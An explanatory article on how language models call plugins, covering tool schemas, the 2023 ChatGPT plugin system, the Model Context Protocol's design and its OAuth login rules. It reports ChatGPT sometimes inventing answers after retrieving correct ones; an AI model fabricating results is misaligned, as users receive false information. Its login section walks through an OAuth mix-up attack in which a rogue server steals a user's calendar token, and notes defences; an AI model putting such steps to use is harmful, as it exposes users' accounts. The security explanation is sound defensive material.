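# Shared plugin protocols for language models, and whether models can do without them

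## How does a language model use a plugin, and which parts can be standardised?

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It can write out an order for a book, but some other program has to place the order. A plugin is an outside service or program whose functions a language model can call: a weather service, a company's customer database, a shop. Each callable function is a tool, and one plugin may offer a single tool or several hundred. The program that runs the model and carries out its calls is the client. ChatGPT is a client, and so is a code editor with an AI assistant. (Research papers also call the client a harness or scaffolding.)

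Clients and services mostly come from different companies, so they need a way to settle how a client finds out what a plugin offers, how it connects, and on whose authority it acts. One way is a shared protocol, a published set of rules that the software on both sides follows. The most widely adopted is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. The other way is to give the model whatever description a service already has and let it work out the rest.

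### One tool call from start to finish

The client first puts a tool schema into the model's context, the text available to the model when it writes. The schema contains the tool's name, a description, and its arguments and their types. A schema for a bookshop's ordering tool might look like this.

```json
{
  "name": "create_order",
  "description": "Order one title. Charges the customer's saved card at once.",
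  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "isbn":     {"type": "string", "description": "13 digits, no hyphens"},
      "copies":   {"type": "integer"},
      "delivery": {"type": "string", "enum": ["post", "collect"]}
    },
    "required": ["isbn", "copies", "delivery"]
  }
}
```

The notation is JSON, a plain-text way of writing named values. A program can check that `copies` is a whole number and that `delivery` is one of two words, but the sentence about the saved card has an effect only if the model takes it into account.

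Suppose a user supplies an ISBN and asks for two copies to pick up from the shop. The model writes a tool call, which is structured text asking the client to run a tool:

```json
{"name": "create_order",
 "arguments": {"isbn": "9780140449136", "copies": 2, "delivery": "collect"}}
```

The shop receives the order only when the client reads this text and sends the order to the shop's server. The server returns a result, perhaps an order number and a collection day. The client adds the result to the context as more text and runs the model again, and the model either answers the user or writes another call. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, describes the same loop in five steps: a request that includes the tools, a call from the model, execution by the client, a second request with the output, and a final response or further calls.

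All of this is text in the context, which creates two practical limits. Schemas take up room, and OpenAI bills for them as input. As a soft suggestion, the company recommends offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, and its newer models can search for further tools and load them when a task needs them. The model can also write calls that don't match the schema, so OpenAI recommends a strict mode that makes them adhere to it. Strict mode would stop the model from ordering "several" copies, but not from giving a valid ISBN for the wrong book.

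### A new tool is not the same as a new format

OpenAI recommends an "intern test" for schemas, which means checking whether a person could use the function correctly given only what the model received. This closely matches zero-shot use, in which a model uses a tool from its description alone, with no examples and no training on that tool. The alternative is fine-tuning, further training that changes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). Fine-tuning works either by imitation of examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. OpenAI suggests it when there are many functions or the tasks are hard.

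A model with no training on a particular tool may still have been trained to call tools in general. For its first function-calling interface, released in June 2023, OpenAI fine-tuned two models. According to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), they were trained to detect when a function was needed and to reply in JSON that fitted the function's signature. A developer could then describe a function such as `send_email(to, body)`, and the model would turn a request to email a friend about coffee into a call to that function. OpenAI could not have trained the models on every developer's functions, but it had trained them on the form of a call. OpenAI's current guide describes the same approach, in which OpenAI inserts tool definitions into the model's instructions in a syntax the model has been trained on.

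So `create_order` would be a new tool in a familiar format. An unfamiliar format could be the shop's own manual, or a call notation that the client expects but the model's training never included. A model might handle new tools well and unfamiliar formats badly, and an experiment that changes only the tools cannot detect this.

### What a standard could fix

The bookshop order involves several agreements that are easy to confuse. A standard could cover any one of them without covering the others.

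| Layer | What it settles | In the bookshop example |
|---|---|---|
| Description | How a service presents its tools | The schema for `create_order` |
| Call format | How the model writes a call and receives a result | The JSON with a name and arguments |
| Transport | How a message travels between client and service | A web request to the shop's server |
| Login | Whose account the client may use, and for what | Which customer's card the shop charges |
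| Memory | What persists between calls, and where | The order number, for a later cancellation |
| Chaining | How one tool's result becomes another's input | A catalogue search that supplies the ISBN |
| Packaging | How the pieces reach a client as one unit | A folder with connection settings and ordering instructions |

The call format sits between the model and the client. Transport and login sit between the client and the service, and the model need not see either. David Soria Parra, one of MCP's two creators, draws this line in Stack Overflow's *No need for Ctrl+C when you have MCP* (2026), an interview: he and his colleague designed MCP to join an application to a data source, which is different from joining a model to one. The text that a model writes can therefore differ from the message that the shop receives, as long as the client translates. (Model vendors do use different call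 formats.)

People who write standards divide the work more coarsely. Kirschner (2026), in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, separates reusable instructions, live connections, packaging, discovery and trust, assigns each to a different specification or party, and argues that no single specification should try to cover them all. MCP covers live connections, and Agent Skills covers instructions, using folders of written guidance, with optional scripts, that a client loads when a task needs them. The scheme has no separate category for memory or chaining, possibly only because Kirschner regards them as the client's responsibility.

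### The adapter arithmetic

The usual case for a shared protocol starts with the number of adapters needed without one. An adapter is code that translates between the schema a model sees and the one a service accepts. If 5 clients each need their own adapter for each of 200 services, developers have to write 5 × 200 = 1,000 adapters. If all the clients and services follow one protocol, each implements it once, for a total of 5 + 200 = 205 implementations. Adding a sixth client then requires one more implementation instead of 200 more adapters.

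MCP's creators started from this problem. In Latent Space's *The Creators of Model Context Protocol* (2025), they said they had modelled MCP on the Language Server Protocol, which dealt with the same multiplication of integrations between code editors and programming languages. Before that protocol, an editor might support one language very well and another poorly, and developers couldn't reuse the good support elsewhere. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) describes the same problem in AI, where every new data source needed a custom implementation.

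The sum is correct, but it assumes, among other things, that every client uses every service. If each of the 200 services had only one client, 200 adapters would be enough, and the protocol would take five more pieces of work than writing those adapters. The protocol starts to save work once services have, on average, slightly more than one client each. A popular service easily has that many, but a company's internal database may not.

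It also counts an adapter and a protocol implementation as equal work. Soria Parra concedes to Stack Overflow that MCP is sometimes difficult to implement, mostly because of its login rules. With the numbers above, the protocol still takes less total work unless an implementation takes nearly five times as much work as an adapter (1,000 ÷ 205 ≈ 4.9).

The assumption that one implementation works everywhere has less support. In August 2026, when MCP was in wide use, *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* (Hou, Wang and Blount, 2026) described how a plugin's author who wanted to reach a second client still had to fork the package and maintain two copies. The MCP server (the program that offers a plugin's tools in the MCP format) was portable, but the wrapper had to change because clients required different folder layouts, metadata and structures for connection settings. Hou, Wang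 and Blount were announcing Google's support for a packaging standard, so they had a reason to emphasise the problem. But Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel had already written that standard together, which suggests the problem was real. A wrapper is much less work than an adapter, but 200 plugins with a wrapper for each of 5 clients still require 1,000 wrappers, so the multiplication returns at the packaging layer.

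The largest assumption is that someone has to write something new for each service. Many services already publish a description for human programmers. If a client could give that description to the model and make whatever call the model returned, developers would need to write only 5 general-purpose readers, and the services would do no extra work.

### The attempt of 2023

OpenAI tried a version of this before MCP existed. In *ChatGPT plugins*, its launch post of 23 March 2023, it predicted that open standards would emerge for the interfaces that applications present to AI, and called its own work an early attempt at one.

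The developer of a ChatGPT plugin put two files on the web. The first was a manifest, `ai-plugin.json`, which held a name and description for people, a separate name and description for the model, a login setting and a link to the second file, all in about a dozen lines. The second file described the web service's operations in OpenAPI, a standard format older than language model plugins. When a user switched the plugin on, ChatGPT put this documentation into the model's context.

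OpenAI did not publish how plugins worked internally. In *The ChatGPT Plugin Specification*, Rickard inferred that OpenAI probably did not fine-tune the model on specific tools, so it could add a new plugin without extra work. Rickard also pointed out that a plugin consisted of a web service and a description of it. It contained nothing about the model, so in theory it would keep working when the model changed.

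*I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data* (Willison, 2023) describes a plugin that let ChatGPT query a database on the website of Datasette, Simon Willison's open-source tool for publishing data. Willison had it running within a day of the launch of ChatGPT plugins. He had never used OpenAPI before, and ChatGPT drafted the plugin's OpenAPI file, which listed a single operation with two parameters, one of them a query in the database language SQL. When Willison asked which of Datasette's add-ons were most popular, ChatGPT wrote a query for the five with the most stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, then turned the resulting rows into prose.

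It also went wrong in ways that bear on how far a description can be relied on. ChatGPT kept trying a command that the database did not allow, and Willison kept adding warnings to the manifest (he later suspected that ChatGPT had not been re-reading the file while he edited it). More seriously, it sometimes invented answers after looking up the right ones. Willison guessed that ChatGPT cut long results short and the model made up what was missing. If so, the fault lay in how the client handled results, and a better description would not have fixed it.

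Microsoft (2023) announced in May that it would adopt the same plugin standard across Bing and its Copilot assistants, and LAION's *Plugins Technical Details* documents partial support for it in Open-Assistant, an open-source rival to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's plugin system lacked users. *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, which Willison wrote in June 2023, noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said plugins did not yet have product-market fit. Willison used ChatGPT's own browsing and code features daily but had found no third-party plugin that he kept using. He agreed with Rickard that people who know what they want can often get it faster with a few clicks on a website. In November, OpenAI took plugins off ChatGPT's home screen on the day of its developer conference, Gizmodo reported. OpenAI ended new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and existing ones on 9 April, according to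 *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on its forum.

OpenAI's stated reason for ending ChatGPT plugins was the success of GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that people could make without writing code. Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* quotes the company as saying that GPTs had "full feature parity" with plugins. OpenAI counted a little over 1,000 plugins in its store and hundreds of thousands of GPTs, but this comparison overstates the success of GPTs, since one could consist of instructions alone, without connecting to any outside service.

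None of these reasons concerns the manifest, OpenAPI or the model's ability to read them, so the withdrawal is poor evidence that the format failed or that models needed a stricter one. OpenAI has since moved to MCP. OpenAI's current documentation, *Plugin architecture*, uses "plugin" to mean an installable package that can hold skills, an MCP server or both.

### Two positions

Both sides of the argument over shared protocols accept that a model can read a plugin's description and work out how to call it. They disagree about how much of a protocol that ability replaces.

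A shared protocol would be useful even if models understood every manual perfectly, because they would still need a client that could open the connection and obtain permission. The protocol is for the ordinary software at both ends of that connection. It should let any client connect and log in to any server without prior arrangement, which the existing web standard for logging in mostly assumed. Soria Parra told Stack Overflow that MCP can leave tool definitions loose because a fairly intelligent model interprets them. He hopes MCP will become the standard but would accept another, and thinks the worst outcome would be to have none.

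The opposing view is that plugins should rely on the model's own understanding, and that hand-built connections get in its way. Mitchell Hashimoto, who has developed many plugin systems, called the ChatGPT interface of 2023 perhaps the most impressive approach he had seen in computing, in which developers describe each operation in human language and "let the model figure it out from there." Imperial College London's *Unwitty burden of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* goes further, describing an MCP server as mostly glue between a service that already works and a model that ought to be able to understand it. It argues that writing such glue for every service is unlikely to scale, even as a shared open-source effort, and that models should work out for themselves what a service is, how to connect to it and how to use it. It acknowledges that models at the time could not yet be relied on to write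 their own connectors.

The case that models can do without a shared protocol is weakened if they struggle with unfamiliar plugins or do worse when someone rewords a schema. If they cope easily, the case for a protocol no longer covers how plugins are described, but its more important part, standardising transport and login, still stands. To overturn that part, a model would also have to manage the connection, using only what the service already provides.

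## What does the Model Context Protocol specify, and what does it leave to the model?

Soria Parra created MCP with Justin Spahr-Summers, a colleague at Anthropic. Anthropic released the first version on 25 November 2024, along with programming libraries and ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other services. The company's Claude Desktop app supported servers that ran on the user's computer. Servers on the internet came later, and much of the work since then has gone into adapting the protocol to them.

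The specification of 28 July 2026 is the fifth version. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of the protocol's libraries at over 400 million a month, a fourfold increase within the year. This figure includes downloads by automated software builds, so it does not measure the number of users. Throughout the specification, "must" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Most of what the model reads falls under "should" or under no rule at all.

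### From discovery to a finished call

MCP messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a general convention for one program to ask another to run something. A request includes a method name and an id, and the response repeats the id alongside a result or an error. The client sends these messages to a remote server as web requests. With a local server, it uses the server's standard input and output, a transport called stdio.

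A client that already has a server's address can begin by sending a `server/discover` request. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026), the reply lists the protocol versions and features that the server supports. It can also include the server's name and plain-language guidance for the model. Every server must answer this request, but clients can skip it. A client that skips it and uses a version the server doesn't support gets an error listing the versions that would work, and tries again. Hefner and Roth set out this procedure in *Make MCP Stateless* (2025), one of the proposals behind the redesign.

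The client then sends `tools/list`. Each tool in the reply has a name, usually a description, and an `inputSchema`, which corresponds to `parameters` in the bookshop schema above. The client converts the list to the format its model's vendor expects and puts it into the context. Two users may receive different lists, because a server can leave out tools that a user has no permission to call.

When the model writes the `create_order` call from the earlier example, the client wraps it in a `tools/call` request. The version below omits the headers common to all web requests, and the notes after the double slashes are not part of the message.

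```text
POST /bookshop HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: create_order
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,                         // the response repeats this
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_order",        // the model wrote the name
    "arguments": {                 // and the arguments
      "isbn": "9780140449136",
      "copies": 2,
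      "delivery": "collect"
    },
    "_meta": {                     // the client adds all this
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
        {"name": "example-client", "version": "1.0"},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities":
        {"elicitation": {}}        // it can put questions to the user
    }
  }
}
```

The server places the order and replies:

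```text
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",      // the server needs nothing more
    "structuredContent": {         // data for programs
      "order": "5521",
      "collect_from": "2026-12-10"
    },
    "content": [{                  // the same data as text
      "type": "text",
      "text": "{\"order\": \"5521\", \"collect_from\": \"2026-12-10\"}"
    }],
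    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The model supplies only the tool name and three arguments, as before. The headers repeat the method and the tool name so that a gateway can direct the request without opening its body. The `_meta` block contains all the client information the server needs, so the server doesn't have to store anything from earlier requests. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires the version and capabilities in this block and makes the client's name optional. In the sample call from the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026), the `_meta` block contains the name but neither required field, so a server that followed the specification would have to reject the call.

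The server reports failures in two ways, depending on whether the model could do anything about them. If a request is malformed or names an unknown tool, the server returns a JSON-RPC error, which the client doesn't have to show the model. If an order fails because the shop has only one copy left, the server returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and a message such as "Only 1 copy in stock". According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client should show this message to the model so that it can adjust the order. The protocol specifies where the message goes, but the server's author determines how helpful it is.

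### Why MCP dropped sessions

Under the previous specification, dated 25 November 2025, a client had to complete a handshake before sending `tools/call`. The client sent an `initialize` request with its version and capabilities, the server replied with its own, and the client confirmed. Vaswani points out in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) that this handshake was compulsory but the server could choose whether to issue a session identifier. If it issued one, the client had to attach it to every later request.

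A handshake is little trouble for a local program with one client. But a busy remote server usually runs as many identical copies behind a load balancer, which spreads requests among them. If one copy holds a client's session and the next request goes to another copy, the second copy has no record of the client. Hefner and Roth write that operators had to tie each client to one copy, and that when a copy crashed, its sessions were lost. In *The next generation of MCP* (2026), Carey, of the hosting company Cloudflare, adds that operators had to preserve or move active sessions whenever they updated the software. The complaint is easier to believe because Carey also writes that the new version removes the need for McpAgent, Cloudflare's own product for running MCP servers with sessions.

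Those problems would justify making sessions optional. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) argues for removing them altogether, because no version of MCP had defined when a session began or ended. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, most desktop clients kept one from launch to exit, and web clients typically opened one per page load. A shop that stored a customer's basket in the session would lose it between two calls from ChatGPT, while a desktop client might mix the baskets of several conversations. The Agentic AI Foundation, to which Anthropic has donated MCP, warns that instructions from one conversation could influence another in the same way.

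Sessions also made clients request tool lists repeatedly. A server could change its list during a session, so a client couldn't safely reuse a list fetched in another session. If an agent started 20 subagents and each used the same 10 servers, the client had to make 200 list requests, even if no list ever changed. Without sessions, it needs only 10. Alexander argues that making sessions optional would not have removed the extra requests, because a client can't know in advance which servers use sessions.

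Few servers seem to have needed sessions. In a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP server repositories, Alexander found that 90% never referred to a session identifier in their own code and 2.5% stored application data under one. These figures rely on classification by a language model. The sample also probably contains many small projects, so large commercial servers may have relied on sessions more.

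The redesign also moved some work to the model. Previously, a database server could offer only `connect_database` and add `query` to the list once the model had connected, so the model could not call `query` too early. The new version forbids this. The server must list `query` from the start, and the model must pass it the connection identifier that `connect_database` returns. The model has to work out the order from the tool descriptions, or from an error after it gets the order wrong. Alexander considers current models reliable at carrying identifiers from call to call, but gives no measurements.

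### What else a server can offer

Besides tools, a server can offer resources and prompts. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification distinguishes the three by whether the model, the client or the user controls their use. The model controls tools. The client controls resources, which are read-only material such as the contents of a file. The user controls prompts, which are ready-made templates that might appear as menu options. The bookshop could offer its returns policy as a resource and "Find a present" as a prompt. A client doesn't have to support all three, and the Model Context Protocol documentation doesn't specify how a client should use the model or manage the context.

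The 2026 version also lets tool schemas be more exact. JSON Schema, the notation for arguments and their types, comes in several editions, and the Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog had already made the 2020-12 edition the default. MCP still did not allow all of that edition's keywords, a restriction that the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog removes. The arguments must still form one object with named fields, but a schema can now contain alternatives, conditions and references to shared definitions. If the bookshop's schema had an `address` argument, these lines would make it compulsory for posted orders only:

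```json
"if":   {"properties": {"delivery": {"const": "post"}}},
"then": {"required": ["address"]}
```

Before, the author would have had to put that rule in the description and hope the model followed it. Now a program can check it. A client may have to simplify such a schema if its model's vendor accepts fewer keywords. Tools can also have an output schema, which may describe any JSON value, including a bare list or number. A server that supplies one must return structured results that match it.

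Each tool list now comes with two hints that help clients avoid repeated requests. `ttlMs` is the number of milliseconds for which the client may treat the list as fresh. `cacheScope` is "public" if a gateway may share the list among users and "private" if the list depends on one user's permissions. A client can also subscribe to notifications of changes, and a notification overrides any time left, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026). Servers should also keep the tools in the same order, because model vendors can reuse earlier computation when the start of a context has not changed. The official Python library defaults to "private" and zero milliseconds, which makes the list stale immediately, and clients may ignore the hints, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*.

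A server sometimes needs an answer from the user before it can finish a call. MCP's term for this is elicitation. Suppose the shop wants the customer to confirm the price. The server returns a result marked `input_required`, which contains the question, the form the answer should take, and a string called `requestState` in which the server can store its progress. The client asks the user the question, then resends the original `tools/call` with a new id, the answer and the same string. Any copy of the server can complete the order, since the second request contains everything it needs. Because the string passes through the client, the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires servers to assume that an attacker may have altered it.

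In earlier versions, the server sent its question over a connection that both sides had to keep open, which kept some services from asking at all. In the release announcement, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase explains that the company's server ran without sessions and so could not easily support elicitation, the protocol's term for these questions. Supabase now plans to ask users to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. A server can ask only if the client has declared support for such questions, and it cannot assume that the client will return with an answer.

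Some choices are awkward to make in text. An optional extension called MCP Apps lets a plugin supply its own interface as a web page, which the client displays in a sealed-off frame inside the conversation. The bookshop's page could show book covers and a calendar of collection days. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release-candidate post, tools declare these pages in advance so that the client can load and inspect them before anything runs. When the customer clicks "Order", the page sends its request through the client in the usual message format, and the client can apply the same consent checks as for a call from the model.

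### Two valid servers for one shop

None of these rules determines which tools the bookshop should have. Here are two servers that its developers might write, in shortened form.

```text
Server A
  search_catalogue(query)
      Find titles. Returns every edition with its ISBN and price.
  check_stock(isbn)
      Number of copies on the shelf.
  create_order(isbn, copies, delivery)
      Order one title. Charges the customer's saved card at once.
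  cancel_order(order)
      Cancel an order before collection or dispatch.
```

Server B
  bookshop(action, book, copies, delivery, order)
      Buy or cancel. "book" can be a title or an ISBN. For a title,
      the shop supplies the cheapest edition in stock.
```

Suppose a user asks for two copies of *Middlemarch* to collect. With server A, the model searches the catalogue, picks an edition, checks the stock and places the order, which takes three calls. With server B, it makes one call, and the shop's software picks the edition. If the user had mentioned earlier that the books were for a university course, the model could use server A to choose an edition with notes, whereas server B would choose the cheapest unless the model supplied an ISBN it had found elsewhere. But server A also gives the model more steps to get wrong. MCP has no rule that favours either server, and a client can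 connect to both without new code.

MCP recommends, but does not require, that tool names be 1 to 128 characters long, contain only unaccented letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots, and be unique within a server. Two servers can each offer a tool called `search`, and the client should then tell them apart, for instance by adding a prefix. Descriptions are ordinary text, so "Buys a book" would be valid for `create_order` even though it doesn't mention that the order immediately charges the customer's card. MCP also does not prescribe when the model should call a tool, or in what order.

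The Model Context Protocol allows a company to offer its services through many servers or through one. Carey recounts that Cloudflare had launched 13 separate servers for its own products by spring 2025, and in February 2026 released a single server for its entire API (the interface through which other programs use its services).

This freedom limits what follows from the adapter arithmetic in the previous section. One protocol lets every client exchange messages with every bookshop, but the shops' tools can still differ. A second shop may call its ordering tool `purchase` and ask for a title where the first required an ISBN. A conventional program written for the first shop's tools would fail at the second, so a model has to read the new schema and work out the difference. MCP therefore also depends on zero-shot use, which its critics present as the alternative to a protocol. Written instructions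 are tied to particular tools too. An Agent Skill that tells the model to call `check_stock` before every order is no use with a server that has no tool by that name.

### Would OpenAPI have been enough?

OpenAPI could already describe most of this. An OpenAPI file gives each operation's description, arguments with their types, and possible responses. It can also state the service's address and login method. Since version 3.1, OpenAPI has used the same 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema as MCP. MCP adds rules for how the client and server interact while connected.

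| Question | OpenAPI | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Which operations can this user call? | One file usually covers all users | The tool list can depend on permissions |
| Has anything changed? | The client fetches the file again | The server gives a freshness period and can send a notification |
| How does the client make a call? | Address, method and position of arguments vary by operation | All tools use the same form of request |
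| Can the service ask the user something? | Each service needs its own convention | `input_required`, then a retry |
| Can it cover a program on the user's computer? | Only if the program runs as a web service | Yes, through stdio |

Several of these differences are small. A general-purpose OpenAPI reader can put each argument where the file specifies, and fetching the file again uses few resources. OpenAPI also permits custom fields, so a service could add a freshness period or wording meant for the model. The last two rows hardly matter for a weather service that answers one question at a time. For such a service, Imperial College London's description of an MCP server as mostly glue seems fair.

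The redesign strengthens this objection. In 2024 Anthropic presented MCP as a way to build two-way connections. The 2026 release announcement describes a change from a stateful, bidirectional protocol to one that uses separate requests and responses, and Carey recommends the result because servers can now run as ordinary web services. A `tools/call` request is now much closer to the exchanges OpenAPI was designed to describe than anything in the first version of MCP was.

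One reply is that developers write OpenAPI files for programmers, with a separate operation for every small function. Copying such a file into the context could give the model hundreds of narrow tools, far more than OpenAI recommends. A developer writing an MCP server can choose better ones. But the developer can also just turn each operation into a tool. And a developer can choose better tools without MCP, by writing a second, shorter OpenAPI file for models, like the one for Willison's Datasette plugin.

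A better argument for MCP is that clients need shared rules too. Tom Moor, head of engineering at the project-management company Linear, told Cloudflare that Linear built its MCP server once and it works with whatever AI client its users bring. An OpenAPI file alone could not have achieved this, because it doesn't specify how a client should pass a question on to the user or which errors it should show to the model. Vendors would have had to agree on those rules separately, producing a protocol that used OpenAPI for its descriptions. ChatGPT's 2023 plugin system was an early version of that design. MCP's designers could probably have kept OpenAPI for describing remote services, but they would still have had to write most of the rules for using those services.

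## Who handles logins and permissions, and can plugin descriptions be trusted?

A model can work out from a schema what belongs in `isbn`, but it can't get into a customer's account by reading alone. The service decides whom to admit, usually by checking for a secret that it or a login provider has issued. A shared protocol therefore seems to matter most for login, because access depends on an agreement between client and service that a model can't infer from text.

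The argument is right about the secret, but the client and service don't always need an agreement. A user can create an API key, a long string that a service accepts from programs in place of a password, and paste it into the client. If the user has already logged in to the service's command-line program, the model can run that program instead. Neither method requires the service to recognize the client, because the client uses the user's own access. With an agreement, the service can also identify which client is acting and give it less access than the user has.

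MCP uses OAuth for logins and permissions, the web standard behind the pages where you choose whether one app may use your account on another. MCP's additions mostly remove the need for the prior arrangements that OAuth usually relied on.

### One user and one calendar

Suppose a user asks a desktop assistant what she is doing on Thursday. Her calendar company runs a remote Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, but the assistant has never connected to it. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the rules, and *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes a similar case involving a company's file store.

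The client first sends its request without credentials. The server refuses and points the client to a short document that names an authorisation server, the system that logs users in and grants access. This system may belong to a different company, such as the login provider that the user's employer pays for. The refusal should also state the scope the client needs, a named permission such as `events:read`. Dissanayaka points out that the client never has to guess where to log in, so nobody can trick it into guessing wrongly.

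Next, the client fetches the authorisation server's description of itself, which lists the addresses for logging in and getting access. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to compare the identifier inside this document with the one it used to find the document. The client must therefore reject a file on an attacker's website that is presented as the description of an honest company's login.

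The authorisation server must then identify the program making the request. Traditionally, a developer registers the program with each service beforehand and receives an ID, which again means a separate registration for every pair of client and service. The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) still gives priority to such an ID where one exists. Where the client and server have no prior relationship, it recommends a Client ID Metadata Document. The client's ID is then a web address where its maker publishes the program's name and the places to which a login may return. The authorisation server reads this document when the client connects. This establishes control of a web domain, and the Model Context Protocol proposal for these documents allows a service to accept any client or only those from domains it trusts.

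The client now opens the user's browser at the authorisation server. She logs in there, so the client never sees her password, and a consent page names the client and asks for her approval. If she agrees, the browser takes a temporary code back to the client, which exchanges it for an access token. To make the exchange, the client must also reveal a secret whose scrambled form it sent at the start. Someone who intercepts only the code can't use it. (This precaution is called PKCE.)

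From then on, the client attaches the token to every request. The token covers only `events:read`, and it works only on this calendar server because the client had to name the server when requesting it. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the calendar server to reject tokens meant for any other server. If it needs to call another company's service, it must get a separate token and may not forward the user's. Tokens should also expire quickly, which limits what a thief can do with one.

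The user then asks the assistant to move her dentist's appointment to Friday. The token doesn't allow changes, so the server replies, in shortened form:

```text
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="events:write"
```

The client starts another authorisation and asks for both read and write access, because a token for writing alone could leave it without the read permission it already had. The user approves, and the client retries the request. The model wrote only two calls, one to read the calendar and one to move an appointment.

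The server's developers decide how narrow the token really is, because MCP doesn't define the scopes. `events:write` may allow a client to move one appointment or delete all of them. If the server's first refusal doesn't mention a scope, the client should request every scope the server lists, so a carelessly built server leads to broad permissions by default. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this fallback because a general-purpose client can't tell which permissions it will need, but it also counts listing every possible scope as a common mistake. According to WorkOS (2026), which sells login software and so has a reason to emphasize the problem, implementations still widely omit two of the protections above, naming the intended server in the request and checking the token's destination on arrival, although both have been compulsory for over a year.

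Consent is also limited because the user approves access once, and the model may then make hundreds of calls. Dissanayaka calls this a gap that the client has to fill, because OAuth can establish that a permission is valid but not that the user would have wanted a particular use of it. Employees using company accounts may not see a consent page at all. Anthropic lets an administrator authorise a plugin once for the whole organisation, so employees find it already connected when they first log in. This saves time, but it means the administrator decides whether a plugin can access an employee's calendar.

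According to the Model Context Protocol release announcement, developers spend most of their integration time on authorisation, which fits what Soria Parra said about the login rules.

### A reply from the wrong server

Most of the 2026 changes to login are modest. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) deprecates Dynamic Client Registration, an older method in which each client posts its details to the authorisation server and receives a new ID. Dissanayaka objects that this method requires the server to keep a record of every client that ever registers. Clients that still use it must now declare whether they are desktop or web programs, because authorisation servers often assumed they were web programs and refused to return a login to the user's own computer. Clients also may not reuse an ID issued by one authorisation server with another. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in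 MCP 2026-07-28*, finds that the changes apply established OAuth practice more explicitly and add no fundamentally new concept.

The change concerning who sent a response needs the most explanation. Suppose a user connects a to-do list plugin that is supposed to show her appointments, but the plugin's authorisation server belongs to an attacker. The attack, known as a mix-up, works as follows.

1. The client sends the user's browser to the attacker's authorisation server and waits for a code.
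2. The attacker's server forwards the browser to the calendar company's genuine authorisation server, with a request that appears to come from the client.
3. The user sees a real consent page, with the name of the assistant she is using, and approves it.
4. The genuine server sends a code to the client's usual return address.
5. The client assumes that the code came from the server it was waiting for, and sends it to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token to her calendar.

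PKCE doesn't help, because the client sends the attacker its secret along with the code. The attacker can pass the token back so that everything appears to work. *Mix Up Attacks in MCP*, a slide deck by Lauber, a Microsoft product manager, illustrates this with a cat that gets into an account belonging to guinea pigs without anyone involved noticing.

The remedy is an extra field in step 4, where the genuine server adds its own identifier, `iss` (for issuer). The client compares this with the server it recorded before opening the browser. Here the two don't match, so the client stops before it gives the code to anyone. Under the 2026 version, clients must make this comparison whenever the field is present.

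OAuth specialists have known about mix-up attacks since 2016. According to the Model Context Protocol release-candidate post, they are more prevalent in MCP's pattern of one client with many servers. Lauber (2026), in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, adds that clients and authorisation servers often don't know in advance which others they will deal with. Besides the issuer check, the other known defence is for the client to use a different return address for each authorisation server, so that the address shows which server is replying. This doesn't work with the Client ID Metadata Document, which MCP uses to admit unknown clients, because the document is a fixed file and can't list a separate address for every server the client might encounter. Lauber gives this as a reason for choosing the issuer check.

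The remaining protection is incomplete because authorisation servers *should* send `iss` but don't have to. A client rejects a response without `iss` if the server has announced that it sends the field. If the server hasn't announced this, the client accepts the response, and the mix-up still works. The specification's maintainers expect to make the field compulsory in a later version.

Desktop clients are also vulnerable because they receive the code at an address on the user's own computer, and no document on the web can prove which program is listening there. A malicious program on the same machine can present the assistant's ID, and the consent page will show the assistant's name. Authorisation servers should display an extra warning in such cases, but this protection depends heavily on the user reading it.

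### Keys and borrowed logins

Here is how the three ways of giving a client access to the calendar compare.

| | MCP login | API key | Command-line login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | A browser login and consent for each client and service; a lot of work for developers | The user creates a key and pastes it into the client | Nothing to set up if the user already has the program |
| Limits on access | The scopes the service defines, on one server, ideally for a short time | Whatever limits the service allows on a key, sometimes none | Everything the user's login permits |
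| Revocation | The user can withdraw one client's access | Deleting the key stops every program that uses it | Logging out stops the user as well |
| Audit | The service can record which client acted for which user | The record shows the key | The record shows the user, perhaps with no sign of a model |

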